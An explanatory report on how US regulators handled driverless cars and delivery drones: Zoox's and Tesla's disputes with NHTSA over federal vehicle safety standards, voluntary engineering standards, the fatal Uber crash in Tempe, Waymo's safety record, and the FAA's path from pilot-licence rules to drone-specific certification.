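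### The commercial exemption

Zoox wanted to charge for rides, so on 22 August 2025 it applied for a commercial exemption under Part 555. The following March, NHTSA asked for public comments in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption, which runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It covers certain requirements in eight standards, most of which the agency was already amending or planning to amend, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

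| Standard | Subject | NHTSA's plans at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 103 | Windshield defrosting and defogging | Amendment proposed |
| FMVSS 104 | Windshield wiping and washing | Amendment proposed |
| FMVSS 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Amendment planned |
| FMVSS 111 | Rear visibility | Amendment planned |
| FMVSS 135 | Light vehicle brakes | Amendment proposed |
| FMVSS 201 | Occupant protection in interior impact | Amendment planned, on sun visors and warning labels |
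| FMVSS 205 | Glazing materials | None listed |
| FMVSS 208 | Occupant crash protection | Amendment planned, on sun visors and warning labels |

Zoox's exemption waives only certain requirements of each standard it covers, including the one on occupant crash protection. The changes NHTSA plans to FMVSS 201 and 208 concern sun visors and labels.

The legal basis for the grant was NHTSA's finding that full compliance would prevent Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, told Carrier Management (2026) that the systems on the Zoox vehicle "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately.

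NHTSA addressed how the vehicles drive through the terms of the exemption. It will issue Operational Authorizations that set out what Zoox may do, and it can update and expand them as the technology matures. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but cannot sell them to the public. It also needs state and local approval before charging passengers.

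### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla has taken the course that Zoox abandoned. Its Cybercab is a two-seat car without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of the cars, after telling NHTSA that it had certified them as compliant with all applicable FMVSS. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency said it would consider how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab (NHTSA, 2026).

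A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests and required a responsible officer to swear to the answers. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully at $139 million.

NHTSA's questions cover two ways Tesla might defend its certificate. Tesla may have attached temporary controls to the car, used them to establish compliance and then removed them. Federal law prohibits making required safety equipment inoperative, so NHTSA asked how removing the controls would be lawful. Carscoops points out that the order does not establish that Tesla did this. Alternatively, Tesla may have concluded that some requirements do not apply to a car without a driver. NHTSA told it to identify each such requirement, give its full reasons, and explain in detail how the car satisfies the sentence about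 the foot control.

Lambert expects Tesla to rely on the second defence. The law requires compliance only with "applicable" standards, and a rule about what a driver does with a foot arguably does not apply to a vehicle without a driver. NHTSA's proposed exception to the foot-control rule for this kind of vehicle weakens the argument, because the exception would be unnecessary if the rule did not already cover such vehicles. Tesla could answer that agencies also amend rules to remove doubt, and that in 1999 NHTSA read the transmission standard flexibly while preparing to rewrite it.

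Tesla will find it harder than Zoox did to claim good faith. A manufacturer may not issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. By the time Tesla put the Cybercab into service, NHTSA had inspected Zoox's similar vehicle, recorded its lack of a brake pedal as an apparent violation and made Zoox remove its claims of compliance.

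Tesla has a strong commercial reason to take the risk. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* explains that Elon Musk, its chief executive, wants to produce millions of Cybercabs, but an exemption would allow only 2,500 a year. Axios thinks Tesla is betting that its reading will survive the audit, or that NHTSA will change the rules before the disagreement has serious consequences. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, told investors, "I feel like we have a partner there." In the earlier model, breaking a rule has a low expected cost for a company that thinks the rule will disappear before anyone enforces it.

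The audit had produced no public result by early December 2026. Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer the Special Order and received an extension to 30 October. It then marked its whole reply confidential. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information". Outsiders therefore cannot tell which standards Tesla considers inapplicable, or whether it used temporary controls.

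Tesla kept expanding in the meantime. It introduced the Cybercab in Dallas in November and planned to begin service in Miami on 10 December, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA does not defend the pedal requirement for driverless cars. It began adapting its standards before the dispute with Zoox, and by late 2022 it had amended the occupant-protection standards to clarify how they apply to vehicles without traditional controls. It took longer to adapt the requirements for equipment the driver uses.

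Besides its proposals on windshield wipers and defrosters, NHTSA proposed changes early in 2026 to the standards on transmission controls and tire placards, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Each proposal contains an exception for vehicles without manual driving controls. For example, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* would no longer require such a vehicle to display its current gear, since the display exists to help a person drive.

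The proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement followed in June. Popa (2026) described the requirement as one of the largest remaining regulatory barriers for companies building such vehicles, in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*. NHTSA also announced plans to amend the standards on dashboard controls, lighting, mirrors and electronic stability control. It expects that companies may no longer need exemptions for individual vehicles if it completes all of this work.

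None of the 2026 proposals to amend the standards was final at the start of December. IT之家 reported on 3 December that NHTSA had proposed changes to six standards and that Morrison hoped to issue final versions soon. One proposal would let a car operate its own turn signals and hazard lights, and let manufacturers add turquoise lamps that show when the car is driving itself. NHTSA stressed when it opened the Tesla audit that "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes.

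NHTSA moved faster on exemptions. In July 2026 it announced an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. The rule allows the head of NHTSA to extend a commercial exemption to vehicles that a company built before receiving it. This makes it less risky for companies to build vehicles before applying for an exemption. The rule could help Tesla if the audit goes badly, although Tesla would then face the annual cap that it has tried to avoid.

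The foot-control rule remains locked in even though no important party wants to keep it for driverless cars and the agency has the power to change it. More than four years after Zoox attached its label, the wording that made the label questionable was still law.

### What each approach cost

| Vehicle | Approach | Time | Limit on fleet under an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's current fleet | Kept the controls | No wait for an exemption | None |
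| Nuro R2 | Exemption | About 16 months | 2,500 a year |
| GM Origin | Exemption | Never received | Not applicable |
| Zoox | Certification, then exemptions | 49 months from certification to commercial exemption | 2,500 a year |
| Tesla Cybercab | Certification | No wait, but an audit from the first day | None, unless Tesla has to seek an exemption |

Zoox's 49 months overstate the delay caused by its decision to certify. The company was still developing its driving software for much of that time, and by its own account the vehicle was not yet on public roads in November 2022. An application in 2022 might also have stalled, as Cruise's did. Certifying also let Zoox run vehicles on public roads during the dispute. Once it applied, the demonstration exemption took two months and the commercial one took eleven.

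The more obvious loss was revenue. Zoox gave free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco from 2025, and more than half a million people had used its vehicles by the time it received the commercial exemption, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year was well above the 64 that Zoox had in August 2025, but it will matter more if Amazon builds as many as 10,000 a year, as it hopes to.

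Waymo's approach has been the safest legally and has let the company grow without a federal cap. Its drawbacks are that each car carries equipment its passengers don't use and that Waymo has less freedom to rearrange the interior. Tesla has so far avoided both the wait and the cap, but it has put a large fleet at risk, because an adverse finding could apply to every Cybercab it has built.

### Evidence about the driving

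Compliance with the FMVSS produced almost no evidence about how well any of these vehicles drive. Zoox's tests for 27 standards covered brakes, glass, lamps, airbags and other equipment. NHTSA acknowledged in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that its regulatory work had focused on the design of vehicles that might carry an automated driving system, not necessarily on the performance of the system itself.

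The exemption for the 2025 demonstration also required Zoox to tell NHTSA about any crash or injury within one business day. Zoox had to report any vehicle that stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without help. Each month it had to report the miles each vehicle had travelled and list every unplanned disengagement of the driving system, every lost connection of more than 15 seconds and every episode of very hard braking. It had to keep video of these events for at least four months.

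Zoox therefore had to tell NHTSA much more about its driving after it admitted it needed an exemption than when it claimed full compliance. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certificate, there will be no exemption to which it can attach similar reporting conditions. The old rules led to useful scrutiny only when a company asked for permission to break them. Even then, the data go to the agency, which can keep parts of them confidential, and a count of hard stops does not show whether a robotaxi is safer than a human driver. Developers have tried to answer that question with process standards and crash records.

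NHTSA also learns about driving behaviour by investigating defects. In March 2025, after NHTSA examined reported collisions, Zoox filed a recall because its software could brake unnecessarily hard and cause a rear-end collision. Testing whether a car has a brake pedal would not have revealed this problem, which Zoox fixed with a software update.

A complaint about Tesla shows the same separation. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers the Cybercab and the Model Y, a conventional car that Tesla uses in the same service. If the allegation is true, the driving system is at fault, and the Model Y's steering wheel and pedals do not prevent the speeding when nobody is in the driver's seat.

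NHTSA is now trying to write a standard for how automated vehicles drive. In July 2026 it announced a three-year, $5 million project with an industry consortium to gather data for the standard, and by December it had run pilot tests at intersections with several developers. The planned tests use many vehicles and pedestrians that engineers can rearrange to simulate complex traffic. Changing the arrangement should make it harder to design a car around a known test, a risk Marchant saw in fixed standards.

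## Early self-driving tests and voluntary safety standards

Companies were testing self-driving cars on public roads long before NHTSA began work on a standard for how such cars drive. No FMVSS governed the safety of automated vehicles as late as March 2024, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Developers could publish a safety self-assessment, as NHTSA suggested in 2017, or follow engineering standards from industry committees. The oldest of these standards, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and was designed around cars with drivers. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are newer and deal more directly with automation. No federal rule required any of them, so developers had much more choice here than Zoox and Tesla had under the FMVSS.

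### Safety self-assessments

NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems*, released in September 2017, listed 12 safety topics, including cybersecurity, crash protection and how a car detects and responds to objects. The agency invited developers to publish Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments explaining how they addressed these topics. Developers could use industry standards or their own methods, and the assessments did not need NHTSA's approval.

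Few companies published self-assessments at first. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained in *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that only Waymo had done so, and that its document read like marketing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, counted 16 self-assessments by late 2019, although California alone had issued testing permits to 62 developers. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB found that the self-assessments varied considerably in detail and in the topics they covered. It blamed the cursory guidance, the lack of any evaluation by NHTSA and the fact that participation was voluntary.

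*Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* examined a wider set of documents, the official business and technical reports of companies with a California testing permit. It found that the companies were aware of the ethical questions their technology raises and prioritised safety and cybersecurity. They also seemed to favour designs that would minimise their liability, partly by relying on existing rules. The Craswell and Calfee model would predict this, but the reports are weak evidence of how the companies' engineers work, because they contain what the companies want the public to know.

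NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index now has 26 entries. It includes Waymo and Zoox but not Tesla, and still lists Apple, which has abandoned its car project. NHTSA does not expect many more entries. Its *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025), a filing to renew the programme, estimated four responses, down from 20 in the previous approval, and allowed 600 hours of work for each.

### Rating a hazard when nobody is driving

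ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means preventing harm from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity goes up to S3, for injuries likely to kill. Exposure goes up to E4, for driving situations that arise very often. Controllability goes up to C3, for hazards people would find difficult or impossible to avoid once the fault occurs. Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements.

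If a fault stops a car's automatic cruise control from slowing for traffic ahead, the resulting crash could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Cars meet slower traffic on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4. The ASIL then depends on how easily the driver can avoid the crash.

| Controllability | Share of drivers who could avoid harm | ASIL for an S3, E4 hazard |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
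| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | D |

If almost any driver would notice and press the brake, the hazard is C1 and the system needs to meet only ASIL B. Without a driver, nobody in the car can press the brake, so the same fault becomes C3 and the rating rises to ASIL D. The standard's usual target for random hardware failures then tightens from one in 10 million hours of operation to one in 100 million. Developers will often need a second, independent braking controller to meet the stricter target. The rating does not always rise this far, because engineers may also count evasive action by other people on the road.

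In one respect, ISO 26262 fits a driverless car better than the brake-pedal rule does, because removing the driver makes the standard stricter in ways that address a real danger.

However, the standard applies only to faults. A car whose cameras work and whose software runs as its engineers intended may still mistake a pedestrian for a parked vehicle in the kind of unexpected situation that Marchant warned about. Raising the rating from B to D makes the computer less likely to break down but does not improve its ability to recognise a person.

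Engineers wrote ISO 21448 to fill this gap. The standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Axios' *Companies look to define safety guidelines for self-driving cars* (2019), published while the standard was being developed, explained that this means the risks that remain when every system is functioning properly. Developers look for conditions that could cause errors in a working system, such as low sun or an oddly shaped load, and then improve the system or restrict where it operates. They also test for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. A preliminary version came out in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

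UL 4600, which the safety-testing organisation UL published in 2020, calls for a safety case from the developer. The case must cover listed subjects, including risk analysis and the validation of the driving system, but the standard sets no pass mark for driving. NHTSA classed all three standards as "process measures" because they govern how a company develops and checks its system. The NTSB noted that UL 4600 was meant for finished vehicles and was not expected to give full guidance on testing prototypes. Developers testing prototypes already had a 2015 guideline from the engineering society SAE, which covered the training and supervision of the people behind the wheel.

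### The Uber crash in Tempe

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. Uber argued that the requirement covered only cars that could drive without a person monitoring them, and that its cars needed constant monitoring. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The permit cost only $150, but it required holders to report crashes and each time the driving system disengaged. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them.

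Arizona placed very few requirements on self-driving tests. Under the governor's 2015 order, developers did not have to apply before testing, but someone inside or outside the vehicle had to be able to direct its movement if necessary.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

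The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid sudden stops for false alarms, Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

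The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, so ISO 26262 was not designed to address this kind of failure, and ISO 21448 did not yet exist. But Uber could have foreseen it without a new standard. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they encountered people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them for that situation.

Uber was relying on the operator to brake, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which suggests the hazard was controllable in principle. But the agency also cited research consistently showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. An engineer who rates a hazard as easily controllable because a person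 is in the driver's seat may be assuming attention that the automation itself undermines.

The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one of two competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the car's sensors worked ideally. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. No FMVSS required this equipment, so the car still met every applicable federal standard with it turned off.

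The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators in each car to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the video. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight.

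Uber had obtained a California permit in 2017 and was also testing in San Francisco at the time of the crash, and its whole fleet of these Volvos used the same system. The permit had evidently not led Uber to redesign the software, so Herzberg's death can't simply be attributed to Uber's leaving a strict state for a lax one. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer.

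### What Uber adopted afterwards

Uber stopped testing and, in November 2018, published a safety self-assessment. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018), five companies had published before it, but only Uber released an outside review of its safety culture alongside its assessment. When Uber resumed testing that December, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it put two operators in each car and drove no faster than 25 miles per hour. Uber had previously disabled Volvo's emergency braking because it conflicted with Uber's radar. It solved the problem in nine months or less by changing the radar's frequency, so the emergency braking could stay on.

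Pennsylvania had created a testing permit that developers did not legally need. All six companies testing there applied anyway, and state officials told the NTSB that the permit's value as a stamp of approval was itself an incentive. The state sent every application back for more documents or clarification before approving it. Developers faced no such questions about their self-assessments. The NTSB urged NHTSA to require self-assessments and evaluate them, but they are still voluntary.

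### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven much further than Uber did, with nobody behind the wheel, and has a far better safety record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a November 2026 Fortune article, covers the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

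The evidence on deaths is more limited. A little over one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average driving would produce about three deaths. A difference of one or two fatal crashes would greatly change the comparison.

Waymo also had serious safety problems in 2026 that barely affect a count of injuries. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On 11 November California barred its cars from freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV said that three cars had entered closed construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The DMV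 called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Even after the June recall, the cars evidently could not recognise every closed road. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, for which it was still developing a fix.

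NHTSA is also asking whether an earlier fix worked. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

These incidents are compatible with an 82% reduction because a car that passes a school bus without hitting a child isn't counted in the crash figures. They matter because a rare mistake of this kind could eventually kill someone, and because they involve a working system that misreads its surroundings, a hazard ISO 21448 covers.

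### Separating the standards from the companies

Waymo's analysis compares its cars with human drivers. To measure what a voluntary standard contributed, researchers would have to compare Waymo's cars with similar ones the company had developed without it, and no such cars exist. Uber's 2018 test cars are a poor substitute because they were prototypes with operators on board, tested years before Waymo drove most of its miles and before UL 4600 was written. The two companies also differed in their sensors, software and management, and careful companies may be more likely to adopt voluntary standards.

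Following one company over time does not solve the problem either. After the crash, Uber changed its software, braking, staffing, training and management within nine months, and it also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. If its cars had never hit anyone again, the lower speed might have been the reason.

California's records of how often each company's driving system disengages are hard to compare across developers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that companies choose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies, and that the DMV itself does not present the reports as comparisons between companies. The numbers can also mislead about a single company. The NTSB cited the criticism that a developer could reduce its disengagements by letting the system continue in riskier situations, while a more cautious developer would report more.

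A better study would need data on when each developer adopted each standard, which parts it followed and whether anyone outside the company had checked its compliance. Researchers could then look for changes in crash rates at companies that adopted the same standard at different times. The self-assessments might have supplied the dates, but NHTSA let each company decide what to put in them.

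## Drones and the rules for crewed aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States, and it wrote most of its rules for aircraft with a pilot on board. When small drones became cheap enough for ordinary businesses, their operators had to work out which of these rules covered them. The FAA granted exemptions where the rules fit drones worst, as NHTSA did with robotaxis. It has also replaced some of the old requirements with rules for drones, so we can see which requirements it thought worth keeping.

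### The 2007 notice and the Pirker case

The FAA set out its policy on drones in a February 2007 notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*. Hobbyists could keep flying under guidance from 1981, which encouraged them to follow a few safety practices such as staying below 400 feet. A business needed an airworthiness certificate, "the same as any other type aircraft". But the FAA was giving civil drones only experimental certificates, of which it had issued five. These were for purposes such as research and crew training and did not allow paid flights, so under the policy a photographer could not use a drone to take pictures for sale.

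Some businesses had been following the hobbyists' guidance and treating it as permission to fly commercially. In the notice, the FAA told them that the guidance did not permit this. A company that can choose which old rules to follow has a reason to pick rules it can meet.

The notice came up in litigation after Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a powered glider around the University of Virginia in October 2011. The glider weighed less than five pounds and sold for $130. A communications company was paying him for video of the campus. The FAA alleged that he flew through a tunnel with moving traffic, passed within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and aimed the glider at a person on a sidewalk, who had to dodge. The agency fined him $10,000 for operating an aircraft in a careless or reckless manner, but did not charge him with flying for money without a certificate.

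Pirker appealed to the NTSB, which hears challenges to FAA penalties. On 6 March 2014 one of its administrative law judges, Patrick Geraghty, threw out the fine. In the NTSB's *Decisional Order* (2014), he reasoned that the FAA could not spend decades asking model flyers to comply voluntarily with safety guidance and then claim that binding aircraft regulations had applied to them all along. He added that if every flying device counted as an aircraft, the FAA could prosecute someone for throwing a paper plane.

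Geraghty also held that the 2007 notice was not binding. If it was a policy statement, as the FAA called it, it had no legal force over the public. If the FAA had meant it as a rule, it was invalid because the agency had skipped the required rulemaking procedure.

The full board reversed the judge that November. In its *Opinion and Order* (2014), the NTSB pointed out that federal law defines an aircraft as any contrivance used to fly in the air, with no exception for small or unmanned ones. The ban on careless flying therefore applied to Pirker's glider. The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether he had flown recklessly, and did not decide whether the 2007 notice was binding.

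That hearing never took place. Pirker and the FAA settled on 16 January 2015, according to Thompson Coburn's *FAA settles trail-blazing drone case for $1,100* (2015). AIN's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015) adds that he admitted no violation and that his fine was the FAA's first for unsafe drone flying.

Operators who obeyed the notice gave up paid work for more than seven years, until the FAA began granting commercial exemptions in September 2014. In return, they avoided the risk of a penalty. That risk looks small in hindsight, since Pirker paid $1,100 for how he flew rather than for working commercially, though he also spent a year and a half fighting the FAA. It is hard to know how many companies held back, because businesses that never started left few records.

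The board's ruling strengthened the case for caution. If a drone is an aircraft, the regulations on airworthiness certificates and pilots presumably cover it directly, whatever the status of the notice. Those regulations fit drones much less well than the ban on careless flying does. The ban doesn't mention equipment or a cockpit, and it addresses the danger that Pirker's alleged flying posed to people on the ground. It is the kind of general principle that Dickinson defends.

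### From a pilot's licence to a written test

Section 333 of a 2012 aviation law let the government approve commercial drone flights case by case before general rules were ready. The FAA gave the first exemptions to six film and photography companies and granted more than 5,000 over the next two years.

The FAA would waive the airworthiness certificate, but it believed Section 333 did not let it waive a separate statutory requirement for a pilot's certificate, so someone who filmed houses for an estate agent with a three-pound drone had to be qualified to fly a plane. When the FAA let Auburn University's flight school charge for drone lessons, it required the instructors to hold pilot certificates, as it had in earlier exemptions. Another applicant, in a petition quoted by the FAA, offered to use pilots with private licences but asked in advance to use less qualified people if the agency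 relaxed its conditions for others.

Training for a private pilot licence includes at least 40 hours of flying. A drone operator can use some of what it teaches, such as how to read an airspace chart or judge the weather, but not how to land in a crosswind or recover from a stall. The training does not cover how to control a drone.

For drones under 55 pounds, the FAA replaced this arrangement in June 2016 with Part 107 of its regulations. Studio Daily's *Sub-55-Pound UAV Operators Must Pass 'Knowledge Test' for Certification* (2016) reported that commercial operators would need to pass a knowledge test instead of holding a pilot's licence. The FAA required only the part of a pilot's education that applied to drones. The change satisfied the statute because the FAA created a new kind of pilot certificate for people who fly drones. In the final text, the FAA also dropped the medical certificate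 requirement but included a provision on careless or reckless operation.

Accident data can't easily show whether safety suffered. Under Part 107, operators must report an accident that causes serious injury or more than $500 in property damage, but they don't have to report how many hours they fly. A rise in accidents could therefore reflect more flying, and a fall could reflect underreporting. The people flying also changed, since many who passed the test would never have trained as pilots. Counts of drone sightings near airports are no better, because witnesses can rarely tell whether the operator was a hobbyist or a business.

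The same lack of data means nobody showed that the pilot's licence prevented accidents. The FAA had required it because of how it interpreted a statute, so replacing it with a test did not remove a proven safeguard.

### Why delivery companies became small airlines

Part 107 let ordinary businesses use drones for photography, surveying and inspection, but it did not allow long-distance delivery. *UAS Drone Delivery Gets Off the Ground*, an article from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the rule excludes "air carrier operations", which generally means carrying property across state borders. A company that wanted to carry other people's goods for payment beyond the operator's sight needed a certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter flights and small commuter airlines. In a report to Congress, the FAA (2023) described this as the only path.

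The requirement surprised companies in an FAA pilot programme for testing drone delivery. Courtney's *Dinner Delayed* reports that many of them learned of it in June 2018, at their first meeting with FAA officials. San Diego's programme manager had earlier asked the Transportation Secretary's office whether the city's delivery plan would pose any problem, and was told it would not. The FAA said that a Part 135 application usually took two and a half years, but that participants in the programme, which was due to last three years, might get through in one.

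The companies working with North Carolina agreed to make deliveries for free while they waited. Zoox later did much the same by offering free rides. In both cases the law required a demanding approval only if the company charged for the service, although passengers and pedestrians face the same danger whether or not anyone has paid.

Ray (2019), in *Expecting A Pizza Delivered By Drone?*, wrote that complying with many of Part 135's technical requirements was "simply impossible" for drones. She and Courtney both mention seat belts and plans for evacuating passengers, and Courtney adds flight attendant training. Applicants prepared formal requests for relief explaining that there would be no passengers.

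Some of this paperwork may have been unnecessary. In an answer reproduced in sUAS News' *Can You Cut And Paste Your Way To Big Drone Money?* (2021), the FAA said that its general rule on crew seat belts does not apply to an aircraft without a crew, so an operator needs no exemption from it. But the FAA did not apply this reasoning to every rule about onboard equipment. Its exemption for UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone subsidiary, covers more than 20 sections of the regulations. The table shows some of the sections listed in the FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), along with the seat-belt rule.

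| Rule for crewed aircraft | Purpose | Result for UPS's drones |
|---|---|---|
| Crew must wear seat belts | Protects the crew | No exemption needed |
| Operations manual must be on board | Lets the crew look up procedures | Exemption |
| Aircraft must carry a two-way radio | Lets the pilot talk to controllers | Exemption |
| Aircraft must carry reserve fuel | Prevents a forced landing | Exemption |
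| Aircraft must stay 1,000 feet above obstacles in congested areas | Protects people and buildings below | Exemption |
| Pilot must hold a commercial licence | Ensures skill and experience | Exemption from 2021 |

The manual requirement clearly fits drones poorly, since nobody is on board to read it. The fuel rule still addresses a real hazard, because a drone with a flat battery can fall on someone, but a reserve measured in minutes of helicopter fuel is the wrong way to deal with it. Flight Safety Foundation's *Amazon Seeks Rule Exemptions for Drone-Delivery Flights* (2019) reports that Amazon also asked for relief from the fuel rule, arguing that its drones would reduce risk to people on the ground because they carried no flammable fuel. That is a fair point about fire, but it doesn't address the risk of a drone running out of power.

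Obeying the altitude rule could have made UPS's drone flights more dangerous. UPS planned its routes at about 275 feet, well below most other traffic. Flying 1,000 feet above the tallest nearby building, as the rule required, would have put its drones in the same airspace as planes. For that reason, the Transport Workers Union supported an exemption from the altitude rule, though it opposed most of what UPS asked for in 2023.

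A drone flying low may hit something. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones struck a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The old rule kept aircraft far above cranes, so an exemption has to prevent collisions in another way. The conditions of UPS's exemption required observers along its routes to report any new obstruction immediately, including one that went up during their shift.

The FAA was much less willing to set aside a rule unrelated to accidents, the federal requirement that US citizens own and control at least 75% of an air carrier. Courtney traces this to the 1920s, when the government wanted to be sure it could call on airlines to move troops. The ownership rule had more effect on who could enter the business than the seat belt rules did, though seat belts got the attention. Matternet, a California company that had carried medical samples in Switzerland, had a Swiss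 founder and several foreign board members, so it could not hold a certificate. It became a supplier instead, and UPS flies its drones. The Israeli company Flytrex worked with Causey, an American charter operator that was already certified.

Wing, which like Waymo belongs to Alphabet, received the first Part 135 certificate for drones in April 2019. That certificate allowed only one named pilot to fly one drone at a time. On 27 September UPS got the first standard certificate, which has no fixed limit on the size of the operation. UPS delivered medical supplies at a hospital campus in Raleigh the same day. Wing got a standard certificate the following month. Amazon, Zipline and Causey followed, but by May 2023 the FAA had certified only five drone carriers.

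### UPS pilots without commercial licences

Part 135 normally requires pilots to have a commercial licence and at least 500 hours of flying experience, even for simple flights in clear weather. UPS asked for an exemption from this requirement in 2019, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; UPS Flight Forward, Inc* (2019), and filed another petition in September 2020. On 27 April 2021 the FAA allowed UPS to use remote pilots without commercial licences. AIN reports that the agency based its decision mainly on UPS's own training programme.

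UPS's pilots now need the Part 107 certificate, a medical certificate and the company's training. The crew cannot alter the drone's route, though the pilot can tell it to hold, turn back, resume or make an emergency landing. Hundreds of hours in a cockpit would therefore be poor preparation for the job. In 2023, UPS still planned to have supervisors with commercial licences at a control centre in Kentucky, from which pilots would fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio.

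In exchange for lifting the old requirements, the FAA imposed new ones. UPS's exemption has at least 76 conditions, compared with 28 on Zoox's first exemption. One of UPS's conditions required enough human observers to watch the sky for at least two miles around the drone. In 2023 UPS asked to use ground-based radar instead on some routes. The radar would warn the pilot if another aircraft was going to come too close, which UPS defined as within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically.

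The Air Line Pilots Association objected that it could not judge the radar because UPS had submitted the test results confidentially. The FAA answered that it had reviewed the proprietary data itself, and it granted the petition. Outsiders had to take much on trust, as they did with Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, but here the regulator had seen the evidence before giving its approval.

UPS told the FAA that it had completed more than 10,000 flights. Those flights provide useful experience of routine problems such as lost connections, but they are far too few to estimate the risk of something as rare as a mid-air collision.

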